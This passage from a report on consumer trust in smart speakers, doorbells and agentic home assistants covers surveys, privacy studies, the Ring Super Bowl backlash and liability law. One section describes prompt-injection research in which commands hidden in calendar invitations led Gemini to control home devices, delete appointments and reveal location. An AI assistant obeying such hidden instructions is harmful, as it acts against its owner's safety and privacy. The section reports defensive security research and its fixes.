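| 2021 | 33% | +6 |
| 2022 | 35% | +2 |
| 2023 | 36% | +1 |
| 2024 | 34% | −2 |
| 2025 | 35% | +1 |
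| 2026 | 39% | +4 |

Edison ran its latest two surveys in January. If it kept to a similar schedule in 2019, that year's figure predates the news that people were listening to recordings. Ownership grew by ten points over the next two years, so the disclosures did not stop people from buying speakers. Growth had already slowed sharply before the disclosures, from 11 points to five, so it is hard to attribute the slower growth that followed to them.

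The four-point jump in 2026 needs more caution, because Edison changed its method that year. *The Infinite Dial 2025* (Edison Research, 2025) surveyed 5,020 people, 1,006 of them by telephone. In 2026 Edison surveyed 2,050 people, all online, and drew half of them from a source that does not use random sampling. People who answer surveys online may well own more gadgets than people who answer the phone. The jump is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, but the new method could account for some or all of it.

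A survey from the following month gives reason to suspect that it did. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) put ownership at 35%, the same as Edison's figure for 2025, though Pew interviewed only adults and Edison included teenagers. It is safest to say that between 35% and 39% of Americans owned a smart speaker in early 2026. Either figure is at least 50% higher than in 2019.

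The flat years in the American market from 2021 to 2025 look more like a sign of distrust, and some people may have decided against a speaker because of what they had read. But British figures count against distrust as the main cause. Ownership of each brand of smart speaker in the UK doubled or nearly doubled over roughly the same four years, according to Edison Research's *Tech Ownership Increases; Social Media Preferences Shift* (2025), and British buyers had access to the same news about the same companies. Perhaps the Americans who wanted a speaker already had one.

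### Video doorbells

Doorbell cameras have spread faster than speakers in recent years. In Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), 41% of adults said their home had a video doorbell, up from 33% in July 2023. Each survey included more than 2,000 people, and the increase is well beyond the margin of error. The 2026 survey added a sentence about the lens and live video feed to its description of a video doorbell, but this seems unlikely to account for an eight-point increase.

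Pew's figure for doorbells is only 18% because Pew counted only doorbells that owners said had AI features, so the two surveys do not conflict. Some of Pew's respondents may also have had such features without knowing it.

The July 2023 survey took place within two months of the FTC's announcement that Ring employees had spied on customers. Over the next three years, video doorbells became more common. The survey does not separate Ring from other brands, so it cannot show whether some new owners avoided Ring because of the case.

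### What owners worry about

Consumer Reports asked the same people about privacy, which makes its survey more useful than a simple count of devices.

| Answer | July 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home has a video doorbell | 33% | 41% |
| Device owners somewhat or very concerned about how much their devices collect and share | 54% | 57% |
| Device owners who feel somewhat or very informed about how well their devices protect data | 46% | 42% |
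| Would not buy a connected device | 11% | 10% |
| Companies should be most responsible for explaining security and privacy | 75% | 78% |

Concern rose slightly and confidence in being informed fell slightly, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The survey shows no sign that owners became more relaxed as doorbells spread. The share of adults who refused to buy connected devices stayed at about one in ten.

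The questions covered devices from fitness trackers to refrigerators, so a person worried about a watch counts the same as one worried about a bedroom camera. They also measured concern over data, which is not quite the same as distrust of a company, since an owner can trust Google and still dislike how much its devices record.

In 2026 Consumer Reports also asked people who would consider a connected device and wanted information about its privacy what they would need to know before buying one. Depending on the question, 55% to 58% said they would not buy a device without knowing what kinds of data it collects, who receives the data or whether the data can identify them. Only about 40% said the same about how long the company keeps the data or supplies security updates.

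These answers are better evidence that people would welcome a privacy label than that they would boycott products without one. They imply that about half of American adults would refuse to buy a camera that did not provide this information, yet Americans have bought millions of devices without it. No product yet carries the US Cyber Trust Mark, and most owners say they do not feel well informed. Shoppers who insisted on a label would have to go without the device, a sacrifice that survey respondents do not have to make. Respondents most often wanted the information on the package (36%), while 17% preferred a website where they could compare products.

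### Owners hear their own recordings

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers about specific recordings from their own homes. The survey took place in February 2019, two months before the public learned about Alexa's reviewers.

Participants installed a browser extension that fetched their history from Amazon or Google and played up to five randomly chosen recordings. The audio stayed in the participant's browser, so the researchers never heard it. After each recording, participants said who was speaking, how long the company should be allowed to keep the clip, and who should be allowed to use it.

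Many users did not know the recordings existed. Only 48% correctly said the companies kept them indefinitely, while 41% thought they were temporary and 4% thought the companies kept nothing. More than half had not known they could look at their history, and only about 8% had ever deleted anything from it.

Most of the recordings did not bother participants. After listening to the clips, they said they would delete about a quarter of them, and 55% of participants would have kept every clip they heard. One said that family members who went through the recordings "would just get bored to death". But several wanted to delete clips because a child or guest was speaking, and one was upset to learn that Amazon or Google had stored a granddaughter's voice.

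Participants objected to quality checks by a computer for 15% of the recordings, and to the same checks by a human employee for 31%. The researchers had not told them that such employees existed. Owners therefore disliked human review before journalists revealed it in 2019, which counts against the idea that alarming news coverage caused the objection. However, they did not object to human review of most recordings.

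Respondents were less accepting of longer storage. They found it acceptable for the company to keep 91% of the recordings for a week, but only 58% for a year. Nearly 78% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it. Among those who wanted a fixed limit, the median was 28 days. Google later offered automatic deletion after three or 18 months, both longer than that median.

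Participants judged more than 10% of the recordings unintentional, even though the extension had removed those the assistants had already marked as mistakes. This is far above the figure of about 1% that emerged in the lawsuit against Amazon. But the sample was small, and owners may regard some requests a company considers valid as mistakes.

The researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and surveyed only speaker owners who were willing to install unfamiliar software. This left out anyone who had avoided speakers over privacy and most people who live with a speaker that somebody else controls, so the results probably understate concern in the wider population.

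### What happens when a policy mentions reviewers

Malkin and colleagues showed that people preferred computers to human listeners, but not whether telling people about the listeners would change their behavior. Brown tested this in an experiment with 499 Americans, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, most of whom used a voice assistant daily.

Brown had each participant read a randomly assigned privacy policy for a voice assistant, then asked how willing they would be to share their voice data to train it. Some policies stated that human reviewers would go through users' recordings, while others gave the impression that the device trained itself. The policies also varied in whose cloud stored the data, how much help readers got in understanding the text, and whether the assistant was Amazon's Alexa or AliGenie, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A control group of 49 read a policy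 that mentioned none of these things.

| Average score | Policy disclosed human reviewers | Policy implied self-training | Control policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern | 5.35 | 5.09 | 4.68 |
| Trust in competence | 5.21 | 5.09 | 5.36 |
| Trust in benevolence and integrity | 4.07 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| Willingness to share voice data | 3.63 | 3.93 | 4.30 |

The differences between the groups in concern and willingness to share were statistically significant, and Brown concluded that disclosing human involvement raises concern and so makes people less willing to share. But the effect was small, as the version of the policy explained only about 1.3% of the variation in willingness.

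The comparison with the control group also doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing reviewers, because the control policy left out the product and the cloud provider too. In the fairer comparison, willingness was 0.3 points lower under the policy that disclosed reviewers than under the one that implied self-training. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 12. The difference is in the direction expected from Malkin's survey, but it is not strong evidence by itself.

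Disclosure had no clear effect on either kind of trust, and both trust scores were slightly higher among people who had read about the reviewers than among those who had read about self-training. The brand affected trust more. Participants rated Amazon well above Alibaba for competence but were not significantly more willing to share their voices with it. This is good evidence for distinguishing trust in a company from willingness to share data with it, because participants could become less willing to share without losing trust in the company.

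One possible reason for the modest effect is that, several years after the 2019 disclosures, many users assumed somebody was listening whatever the policy said. Brown measured how far participants believed that people took part in the training. Those whose policy mentioned reviewers averaged 5.40, but those whose policy implied self-training still averaged 4.21.

The experiment weakens the case for companies keeping quiet about human review, as Amazon, Google and Apple had done. Brown's participants objected only slightly when a policy disclosed it in advance. People who learn about it from a newspaper after years of use may react very differently, which the experiment did not test.

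### Why people keep devices that worry them

Researchers call the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour the privacy paradox. Several explanations fit home assistants and cameras, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

A low price makes it easy to set a vague worry aside. Amazon still discounts its cameras heavily, as ABC News' *Ring cameras are 60% off for Amazon Prime Big Deal Days* (2026) advertised in October. The article shows that prices were low, but not that they overcame people's doubts. Testing that would require comparing how worried and unworried shoppers respond to the same discount.

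Owners who want to leave Ring must buy another camera, install it and learn a new app. In *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?*, Kenney (2026) recommends cameras that store video at home, and uses a set that saves its recordings to a hub. These are a real alternative, but switching to them means paying twice. Ring can also add features such as Search Party after the sale, so customers may be committed to a camera before they know everything it will do. This lock-in can explain why people keep a device they have come to distrust, but not why so many homes acquired their first video doorbell after 2023.

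Some people may be resigned to companies collecting their data whatever they do. One of Malkin's participants wondered whether the speaker was recording everything for a government database and concluded, "Probably does", but still owned the speaker. Such remarks suggest resignation, but survey answers don't distinguish resigned owners from those who have weighed the risk and accepted it. The strong interest in automatic deletion suggests that many owners had not given up on privacy and wanted a protection they only had to switch on once.

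**Unawareness.** The evidence for this is much better. Half of Malkin's participants did not know how long the companies kept their recordings, and nearly a quarter said they would take new precautions because of what they had learned from the survey. Ring's experience with Search Party also supports this explanation. Its chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, told the newsletter writer pogueman, in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, that the company had announced the feature months earlier and emailed tens of millions of customers about it several times without any pushback. The objections began when people saw it in a television advertisement. Siminoff takes this as proof that Ring hid nothing, which is fair, but it also illustrates how few people read such emails.

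However, few owners are unaware that their devices collect data. In both 2023 and 2026, only 5% of device owners told Consumer Reports that they had not thought about their devices collecting and sharing data.

**Some owners think the benefits are worth the privacy risk.** Many have reasonably decided that a request for a song or a kitchen timer is not sensitive. In Malkin's survey, 72% said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, and participants accepted the use of three-quarters of the recordings to improve the service. Some thought that keeping recordings helped the assistant understand them better. The owner of a video doorbell may likewise accept some loss of privacy in return for a picture of whoever took a parcel.

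This explanation probably covers more owners than the others do, but their judgement depends on the quality of their information. Someone who believes that the company deletes recordings quickly has not agreed to indefinite storage. Owners also consider mainly the benefits to themselves, although Malkin's participants became noticeably more protective once they heard a child or guest on the recording. A judgement about ordinary requests does not extend to a bedroom conversation that a speaker records by mistake.

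Part of the paradox may come from measuring people's concern about privacy rather than their interest in it. In another part of the dissertation, Brown developed a measure of this interest, which includes whether people find privacy meaningful and feel able to do something about it. The measure was better than privacy concern at predicting whether they would complain, ask a company to remove their information or disclose less. A person can be very concerned about a speaker but never open its settings because they don't know what to do there.

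### What the ownership figures cannot show

National ownership figures cannot be used to tell whether the 2019 disclosures put off buyers, because nobody can observe what ownership would have been without the disclosures. If 36% of Americans would otherwise have owned a smart speaker in 2021, instead of 33%, then the companies lost millions of customers even though ownership kept rising.

Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the incidents. The pandemic began in 2020 and kept people at home, where a speaker is most useful, and Edison's figure rose by six points the next year. Prices and products also changed. Apple, Google and Amazon altered their privacy settings within months of the disclosures, so any later figure reflects both the incidents and the companies' response.

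A better study would compare customers of the company in the news with similar customers of a rival, before and after the story. If *R* is the share of Ring customers who cancel each month and *N* is the share for a rival, the estimated effect is

(*R* after − *R* before) − (*N* after − *N* before).

To take invented numbers, if cancellations rose from 2% to 5% at Ring and from 2% to 3% at the rival, the story would account for two points of Ring's three-point rise. Subtracting the rival's one-point rise removes the effect of anything common to both companies, such as a recession or the end of a sale.

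The method fails if the news also affects the rival. This would be a serious problem for a study that compared Ring with Google's Nest, an obvious choice, in February 2026, because the recovery of Nancy Guthrie's doorbell video that month was unsettling news for Nest customers too. A researcher would do better to use several rivals and a longer record from before the events, to check that cancellations at the different companies normally rise and fall together.

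To find out whether a company can repair trust after a breach, a researcher needs an experiment that varies the company's response. All participants would read about the same incident. Some would then read an apology, others would learn that the company had made human review opt-in or hired an outside auditor, and a control group would read nothing further. The researcher would measure belief, disclosure and use separately, and preferably measure them again some months later. Neither Malkin's survey nor Brown's experiment does this, because both study attitudes to a practice rather than recovery from a scandal.

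Ring could run a more realistic test with its own customers. It is introducing Throw Away the Key Encryption in phases, so some customers get it before others. If Ring chose the order at random, it could see whether customers with the stronger protection kept their subscriptions longer or became more willing to put a camera indoors.

### Whether owners left Ring

The backlash against Search Party is the best recent test of whether anger turns into lost customers, because it began suddenly and drew a lot of attention. People posted videos of themselves taking down their cameras. Kenney mentions an owner in Seattle who filmed herself removing hers and making a rude gesture at it. Some people smashed their cameras, and others returned them to Amazon.

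Measures of opinion from that week differ. *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm*, an analysis by PeakMetrics, a company that tracks online discussion, described a privacy backlash on February 9 and 10, just after the game, when daily mentions of Ring peaked. But when the polling firm HarrisX (2026) showed Super Bowl advertisements to a national sample of 9,707 adults, Ring's came second out of 70. More than 500 people rated each advertisement on qualities that included how much they liked it, whether they believed it and how it affected the company's reputation.

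Both findings can be right. People who post about a company are those with the strongest feelings about it, whereas HarrisX surveyed people regardless of whether they cared. The findings also cover reactions to different things. HarrisX's respondents judged a short film about a lost dog. According to PeakMetrics, the online conversation began with enthusiasm for the dog-finding feature and turned hostile over the next two days, as people discussed Ring's planned partnership with Flock Safety. The feature had no connection with Flock (Associated Press, *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm*, 2026), but many viewers linked the two. Siminoff called the response "definitely an overreaction" by people who did not necessarily know how the feature worked.

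Neither source measured what owners did. Ring's critics offered videos and Siminoff gave his opinion, but neither provided a count of cancellations. In June 2026, four months after the advertisement, Kenney found "no evidence of a mass exodus yet", which fairly describes what was publicly known.

The Consumer Reports survey from April 2026 does not fill the gap, although it found more doorbells than ever. Its previous measurement was in 2023, so almost three years of growth could hide a fall in the last two months. The survey is also too small to detect a moderate loss. In a letter to Ring, the US congressman Krishnamoorthi (2026) put the number of Americans with its doorbells at about 10 million. If 1% of them took their doorbells down, that would be 100,000 people, enough to fill social media with videos for weeks. But they would be less than 0.1% of American adults, and the survey's margin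 of error is 2.5 percentage points.

Daily tracking would give better evidence. YouGov's *The ad plays that paid off on Super Bowl Sunday 2026* (2026) compared brands in the week before the game with the week after, asking what people had heard about each brand and whether they would consider buying it. The two measures often didn't change together. People heard better things about Pepsi Zero Sugar after the game but were slightly less likely to consider buying it, while the appliance maker Bosch had the opposite result. Hostile talk about Ring is therefore weak evidence that people stopped wanting its products. The article gives no figures for Ring, though the same comparison would be easy to make.

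Records of what people do with their phones are even better evidence. Later that February, OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War angered some ChatGPT users. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that Americans deleted the app almost four times as often on one Saturday as on the day before. A similar spike for the Ring app would show that the anger had reached actual customers, although removing a doorbell takes more work than deleting a chatbot app. Amazon can measure customers' reactions more directly, since its servers record how many cameras went offline after the Super Bowl and stayed offline.

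## What the record implies for home assistants that act on their own

Owners who kept a speaker despite their doubts may find that it can now do much more than when they bought it. An agentic home assistant plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying, booking or unlocking, with little supervision. In most of the incidents since 2018, someone heard or saw something they should not have. The same faults can cause new kinds of harm when an assistant can also spend money and open doors.

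### What the assistants can do in late 2026

Alexa+ acts mostly through shopping and bookings. It can buy tickets, order a ride or reserve a table once customers have linked the relevant accounts, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. PPC Land's *Alexa gains Expedia, Yelp, Angi and Square to handle travel* also lists Angi and Thumbtack, which people use to find tradespeople. Auto-Buy automatically buys a product when its price falls to a level the customer has set, Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported. Scheduled Actions can fill a cart for the customer to check before paying. In July, Amazon announced Amazon Wallet, a tool for voice purchases, according to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026).

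With the newest speakers, Alexa can control and see more of the home. In October Amazon (2026) released a $99.99 Echo Dot, the first Dot to connect directly to lights, locks and thermostats. It also sells a version of the Echo Studio with a camera for $30 more than the ordinary one. The camera lets Alexa recognise a cereal box and help reorder it, and lets the owner look into the room from a phone. Amazon left the camera out of its new bedside clock. Rao (2026) reports in *Ring's upcoming smart lock addresses battery worries with a hand crank* that Ring's first smart lock will accept Alexa commands but will not go on sale until early 2027.

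Apple designed its new assistant, Siri AI, to search a person's messages, emails and photos and to act across apps, for example by drafting an email (Apple, 2026). It released Siri AI in September and began selling HomeView, a screen for controlling the home, on November 13. HomeView recognises up to six people by their faces and shows each person their own calendar and messages (MacDailyNews, *Apple unveils Apple HomeView, a new way to enjoy entertainment, stay connected*, 2026). It costs $299, and Apple's new Apple TV box also has microphones for Siri (MacRumors, *Welcome Home*, 2026).

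Google began moving its speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home in October 2025. Subscribers can ask Gemini what their cameras recorded, or have it set up an automation they describe in ordinary words. In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was planning a speaker with a camera, but this was not an announcement by OpenAI.

Assistants described as "agentic" vary widely in how independently they act. In most of the makers' own examples, a person still approves any irreversible action before the assistant takes it. Auto-Buy is an exception, because the customer agrees to a purchase without knowing when or whether it will happen.

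### Letting the plumber in

Suppose an owner leaving for work tells the assistant, "Let the plumber in at three and pay him." The table shows how such a request might work. It is based on features that Amazon and Ring describe separately, and on inference where there were gaps, not on a test.

| Step | Data used | Permission needed | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the time | The owner's calendar, perhaps emails | Access to the calendar | A transcript of the request |
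| Book the plumber | Name, address, type of job, free hours | A linked account, and the owner's agreement to the details | An email to the owner and a booking at the plumber's company |
| Recognise him | Doorbell video | Camera alerts turned on, and the visitor's consent to a face scan where the law requires it | A video clip, perhaps with a written description |
| Unlock the door | The lock's status and a code | Voice unlocking turned on, and the code | An entry in the Ring app |
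| Pay | A stored card and the price | The owner's approval, or a rule set in advance | Order history and a card statement |
| Remember the visit | The plumber's name, the price, the owner's opinion | A request to remember it | A note in the owner's account |

Booking has the clearest safeguards. Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+* describes an assistant that lists businesses, asks for any missing details and reads everything back before sending it. If cancelling would incur a fee, Alexa has to mention it and get the customer's agreement. But customers with questions about a completed booking have to contact the business, even if the plumber came on the wrong day because Alexa misheard the request. The business could fairly reply that it had followed the booking it received.

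A home assistant would find it harder to recognise a plumber than to book one. Face recognition cannot identify him on his first visit, because the owner has not yet put a name to his face. The assistant would have to rely on the time, his clothes and perhaps his van. Software that describes video can still make elementary mistakes. In late 2025, a reviewer for Ars Technica received a summary from Gemini for Home reporting a deer in the family room, where there was only a dog. A mistake like that would be dangerous in a system that decides whom to let in. A safer design would have the owner look at the doorbell's video and ask the visitor which company he is from.

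For locks that work with its alarm system, Ring requires owners to turn on voice unlocking and create a code, which Alexa asks for each time. The app's history lists every voice unlock. Consumer Reports had to set up a PIN before Google Assistant would control a lock it was testing. A spoken code works against someone shouting commands from outside, but less well against a visitor who hears the owner say it.

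With the owner at work, the plumber would probably need his own keypad code, ideally one that worked only that afternoon. A customer wanted this in *Sync Guest Schedule with Smart Locks*, a post on Ring's community forum. The post quotes Ring as saying that its guest schedules applied only to the alarm's keypad and not to smart locks, so a guest's code opened the door at any hour. Ring may have changed this since. Apple has offered temporary guest access since 2024, in iOS 18, according to CE Pro's *Apple Unveils New Features in tvOS, iOS Home Controls, Home App*.

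"Pay him" is the vaguest part of the request because it gives no amount. The assistant would be paying before the work is done if it pays at three, or before anyone has checked the work if it pays when the plumber leaves. The owner could set a limit in advance, much as with Auto-Buy, but software can verify a low price more easily than it can verify that a pipe has stopped leaking.

Small error rates add up over a task of this length. If the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five steps right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), so about one visit in 20 would go wrong somewhere. The 99% is invented, but the calculation shows why a few confirmations are worthwhile. Asking at every step would leave the owner doing most of the work, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask before the steps that are hard to undo. A phone call can fix a misread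 calendar, but opening the door to the wrong person could do much more harm.

### How the old failures change

A false activation can already lead to a wrong action. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a remark about Alexa ordering a dollhouse, and viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order one. In 2018, a Portland family's Echo sent a conversation of theirs to an acquaintance.

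At the rate cited in the lawsuit against Amazon, one to three false activations per device each month, a home with three devices would have between 36 and 108 a year. Nearly all of them lead to no action because no usable command follows. Assistants that understand loosely worded requests may act more often, since they could find an instruction in conversation that an older Alexa would have ignored. This is an inference, and there are also reasons to expect fewer mistakes. Amazon says a new chip in the Echo Dot improves its detection of conversation, and the company's *Conversations with Alexa+* says Alexa+ asks a question when it does not understand. But the Echo in Portland also asked a question, and it mistook a word from the couple's conversation for the answer.

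Human review could reveal more than it did in 2019, when reviewers heard mostly isolated clips a few seconds long. Amazon now groups related requests into a single "chat", and its reviewers may judge whether an answer was accurate, appropriate and "properly personalized". Judging personalization seems to require knowing something about the person. It is plausible but not established that reviewers read whole conversations, because Amazon does not specify how much of a chat they see.

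The change in retention is much better documented, because companies advertise it as a feature. Alexa+ can keep notes on whatever a customer asks it to remember. Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* gives a son's shoe size and a mother's birthday party as examples. Anyone using a supported device on the account can access the notes, so a babysitter could ask for them. This matters more if the owner has asked Alexa to remember something sensitive, such as where the spare key is.

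Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what the assistant learned from it. Amazon may keep a record of the products a customer searched for. If a customer marks an answer as bad, Amazon keeps the transcript of that exchange even after the customer deletes the original. Some of this is unavoidable, since a shop needs a record of its orders. But Amazon has also made deletion slightly harder. The command "Delete everything I said today" does not work with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, so customers have to open the app or the privacy settings. This matters because few of the speaker owners in Malkin's survey had ever deleted anything.

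Customers who choose not to save recordings lose Voice ID and, with it, personalised shopping and reminders, as Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* pointed out before the change of March 2025. Voice ID is also one of the few ways a shared speaker can tell the owner from a visitor, so a household that asks Amazon for more privacy may be less protected from its own guests.

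A hijacked account is the most worrying case. If a smart lock is linked to a Ring account, an intruder might be able to open the front door as well as watch and talk through the camera. A spoken code offers limited protection, because creating one in the Alexa app requires the Amazon account password, which the intruder may already have. Two-step login is a stronger barrier than either the code or Ring's new encryption, which protects video but not locks.

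People who know both the password and the address, such as former partners, are a greater danger than strangers trying leaked passwords from another country. Opening a door is useful only to somebody standing outside it, and those strangers usually aren't, so there is no need to assume a wave of remote burglaries.

### Instructions hidden in a calendar

An agentic assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, a risk that barely appeared in the earlier incidents. The assistant reads emails, web pages and appointments written by other people, and its language model cannot reliably separate information from instructions. If an attacker hides a command in that text, the assistant may follow it as though the owner had given it.

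In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text hidden in ordinary items such as calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini control devices in a home. *Invitation Is All You Need* describes 14 attacks on Gemini through its web and phone versions and Google Assistant. When the owner later asked Gemini about the day's appointments, it could switch off lights, open shutters or turn on a boiler in the researchers' test apartment. Other attacks deleted appointments or revealed the user's location. The team rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical.

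Gemini used permissions that the owner had given it, so the researchers needed no password and did not have to break into any device. Two-step login and encryption would not have stopped them. The lock's history would also have looked normal, because the command would have come from the owner's own assistant.

The researchers reported the technique to Google in February 2025, months before publishing. Google added software to look for suspicious instructions, tightened its handling of links and made Gemini ask for confirmation more often before taking sensitive actions. It said it knew of no criminals using the technique. The researchers ran their experiments on their own devices under controlled conditions, and the results do not show how often an attack would succeed against the version of Gemini in use today.

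Google's fixes did not end the problem. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another calendar-invitation attack on Gemini, which extracted details of private meetings, and Google fixed that too. The attack involved no home device, but it suggests that filters catch the wording of known attacks better than they catch the general method. Asking the owner to confirm an action offers firmer protection, because an owner who asked about lunch will notice a question about the boiler. But this depends on the owner listening, and people who hear ten such questions a day may begin to agree out of habit.

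### Robots with a person behind the camera

Some home robots bring back human review more directly. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said that its staff could steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. They do this by watching the customer's home through the robot's cameras. A person remotely controlled NEO during every task it performed for Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal. 1X's chief executive told her that the company could not improve the robot without customers' data.

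1X deserves credit for openness. A buyer who knows that an employee will fold the laundry by remote control can make a much better informed decision than Alexa's customers could in 2019. The company also said that owners would approve each session, could put rooms off limits and could have the software blur people. iRobot lacked precautions like these when images from its test vacuums leaked in Venezuela.

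An owner who lets a remote worker operate a home robot can consent only for themselves. A child or a cleaner who walks past hasn't agreed to be seen, and may be easy to recognise in a familiar kitchen even if the video is blurred. The worker can also use the robot's hands to open a drawer. To catch this, the company would need to keep a record of each session and have someone check it, which Ring did not routinely do in 2017.

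The faults in DJI and Shark robot vacuums that came to light in 2026 resulted from badly set cloud permissions rather than a bad decision by artificial intelligence. Humanoid robots can have the same fault, and they are stronger than vacuums.

### Who answers for a mistake

Several statutes govern home agents, few of them written with such products in mind. The European Union's AI Act does little for an owner whose assistant lets in the wrong person. Since August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless that is obvious, which helps a plumber who gets a call from somebody's assistant. The act's heavier duties, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight, apply to uses that it lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The list omits booking a tradesman and opening a door, but it includes identifying people at a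 distance by their faces, and a lawyer could argue that this covers a doorbell that names visitors. The act puts no duties on householders who use AI for purely personal purposes.

Europe's new product liability rules address the problem more directly. They apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and count software as a product. A customer can claim compensation for an injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. The customer does have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, though courts can presume this in cases that are too technical to prove. If an assistant overheated the water and scalded a child, the family would have a reasonable claim. The rules exclude privacy violations and purely financial losses, such as money the assistant paid to the wrong plumber. The European Commission had proposed a separate law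 to make claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025.

Ordinary consumer law offers some protection when an assistant orders something by mistake. Europeans can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so they could return an unwanted box of cereal. The right does not cover urgent repairs that the customer has asked for, so a customer may have to pay for an emergency plumber the assistant called by mistake.

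American law is clearer about whether software can form a binding contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows this even if no person reviewed what the software did. A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can sometimes cancel, provided the software gave no chance to correct it. Alexa reads back the details, which helps prevent errors but also weakens this defence by giving customers that chance. The act offers customers less protection when they spoke clearly and the software made the mistake.

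Who is liable for an assistant's actions could also depend on whether it acts for the customer or the seller. Alexa looks like the seller's agent when it sells a customer Amazon's own goods, and more like the customer's when it books an outside plumber. Amazon's advertising makes the distinction harder to draw, because an assistant that earns money from the businesses it recommends serves both them and the customer. Amazon's *Alexa+ Agentic Ads* promotes advertisements that customers can act on in conversation, for instance by choosing seats for a concert and buying the tickets.

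Payment law was written to deal with theft, and a US cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But if the owner gave the assistant permission to pay, a bank may argue that even a bad purchase was authorised. That argument would be difficult to make after a prompt injection, when the instruction came from a stranger.

Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself in court by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, and the company may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that the customer was partly at fault.

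Another California law, which may cover some home assistants, requires safeguards for companion chatbots, such as a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship over several conversations nor tend to provoke an emotional response. Amazon says that Alexa+ can sound "excited or empathetic" and remembers preferences from earlier conversations. Alexa+ may therefore fall outside the exemption, although the law would apply only if the assistant could also meet a user's social needs.

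Guests and tradespeople again have the least protection. The plumber in the example has had his arrival filmed, his movements logged and his work described in a note, all under an agreement between the owner and Amazon. Judge Lasnik's ruling on people who live with somebody else's Alexa helps him only a little, because it concerned accidental recordings of conversations. A door log or a stored opinion would require a different legal claim. In Europe he could ask the company for his data under the GDPR, but he would first have to know that the data existed.

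### How much the assistant needs to know

Makers justify collecting so much data by arguing that an assistant needs context to be useful. They are partly right, because a system that cannot see the calendar cannot tell which plumber or which three o'clock appointment the owner means, and asking each time removes most of the convenience. Amazon also wants real requests to train its software. It reports that customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much as before and make more complicated requests. The figure comes from a product announcement, and people may be talking more because Follow Up Mode makes it easier, but some of the increase probably reflects a better product.

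The argument for cloud processing is sound, but a company can process a request in the cloud without keeping it. Even Apple, which has the most to gain from doing everything on the device, sends some Siri AI requests to its servers. Apple says that these servers do not store the personal data in a request or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this. Apple also says that it stores household data from its Home app in a form it cannot read.

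Apple's approach therefore suggests that a personal assistant need not leave a permanent history with its maker, but it does not prove that a private assistant could do everything Alexa+ does. The tasks in Apple's announcement, such as finding a hotel booking or adding a recipe to a notes app, mostly stay within the customer's own devices. They involve less risk than hiring a stranger and leave fewer records with other companies.

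Privacy of this kind also costs more. HomeView is three times the price of an Echo Dot, and Siri AI can use a person's calendar and messages there only if the household also has a recent Apple device. In June, Apple said Siri AI would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU at first. A family that cannot afford the hardware, or lives where Siri AI is limited, has to choose among assistants that keep more of its data. Other makers could narrow the gap. Apple is adding AI search and video summaries to its Home app, according to CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem* (2026), so a company evidently does not need to hold an archive it can open to offer these features.

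Local storage can also protect the company from legal claims. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Apple's face recognition on iPhones because the face data stayed on customers' phones, under their control. If HomeView handles faces the same way, Apple has a defence that Amazon lacks in its voiceprint case.

The makers' argument is weakest on how widely they share context. Booking a plumber requires an address, a time and a description of the leak, but Amazon allows itself to share much more when it thinks this would help. In its own example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may share the customer's taste in music as well as earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. This might improve the playlist slightly, but few people shopping for a snorkel would expect a music company to find out. Amazon also uses conversations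 to improve other services, such as product search, which has little to do with understanding speech.

An assistant could instead request each piece of information when a task needs it and discard it afterwards. The owner would lose some pleasant surprises and might occasionally have to repeat a preference. Booking the plumber would work just as well, because it doesn't require access to the rest of the calendar.
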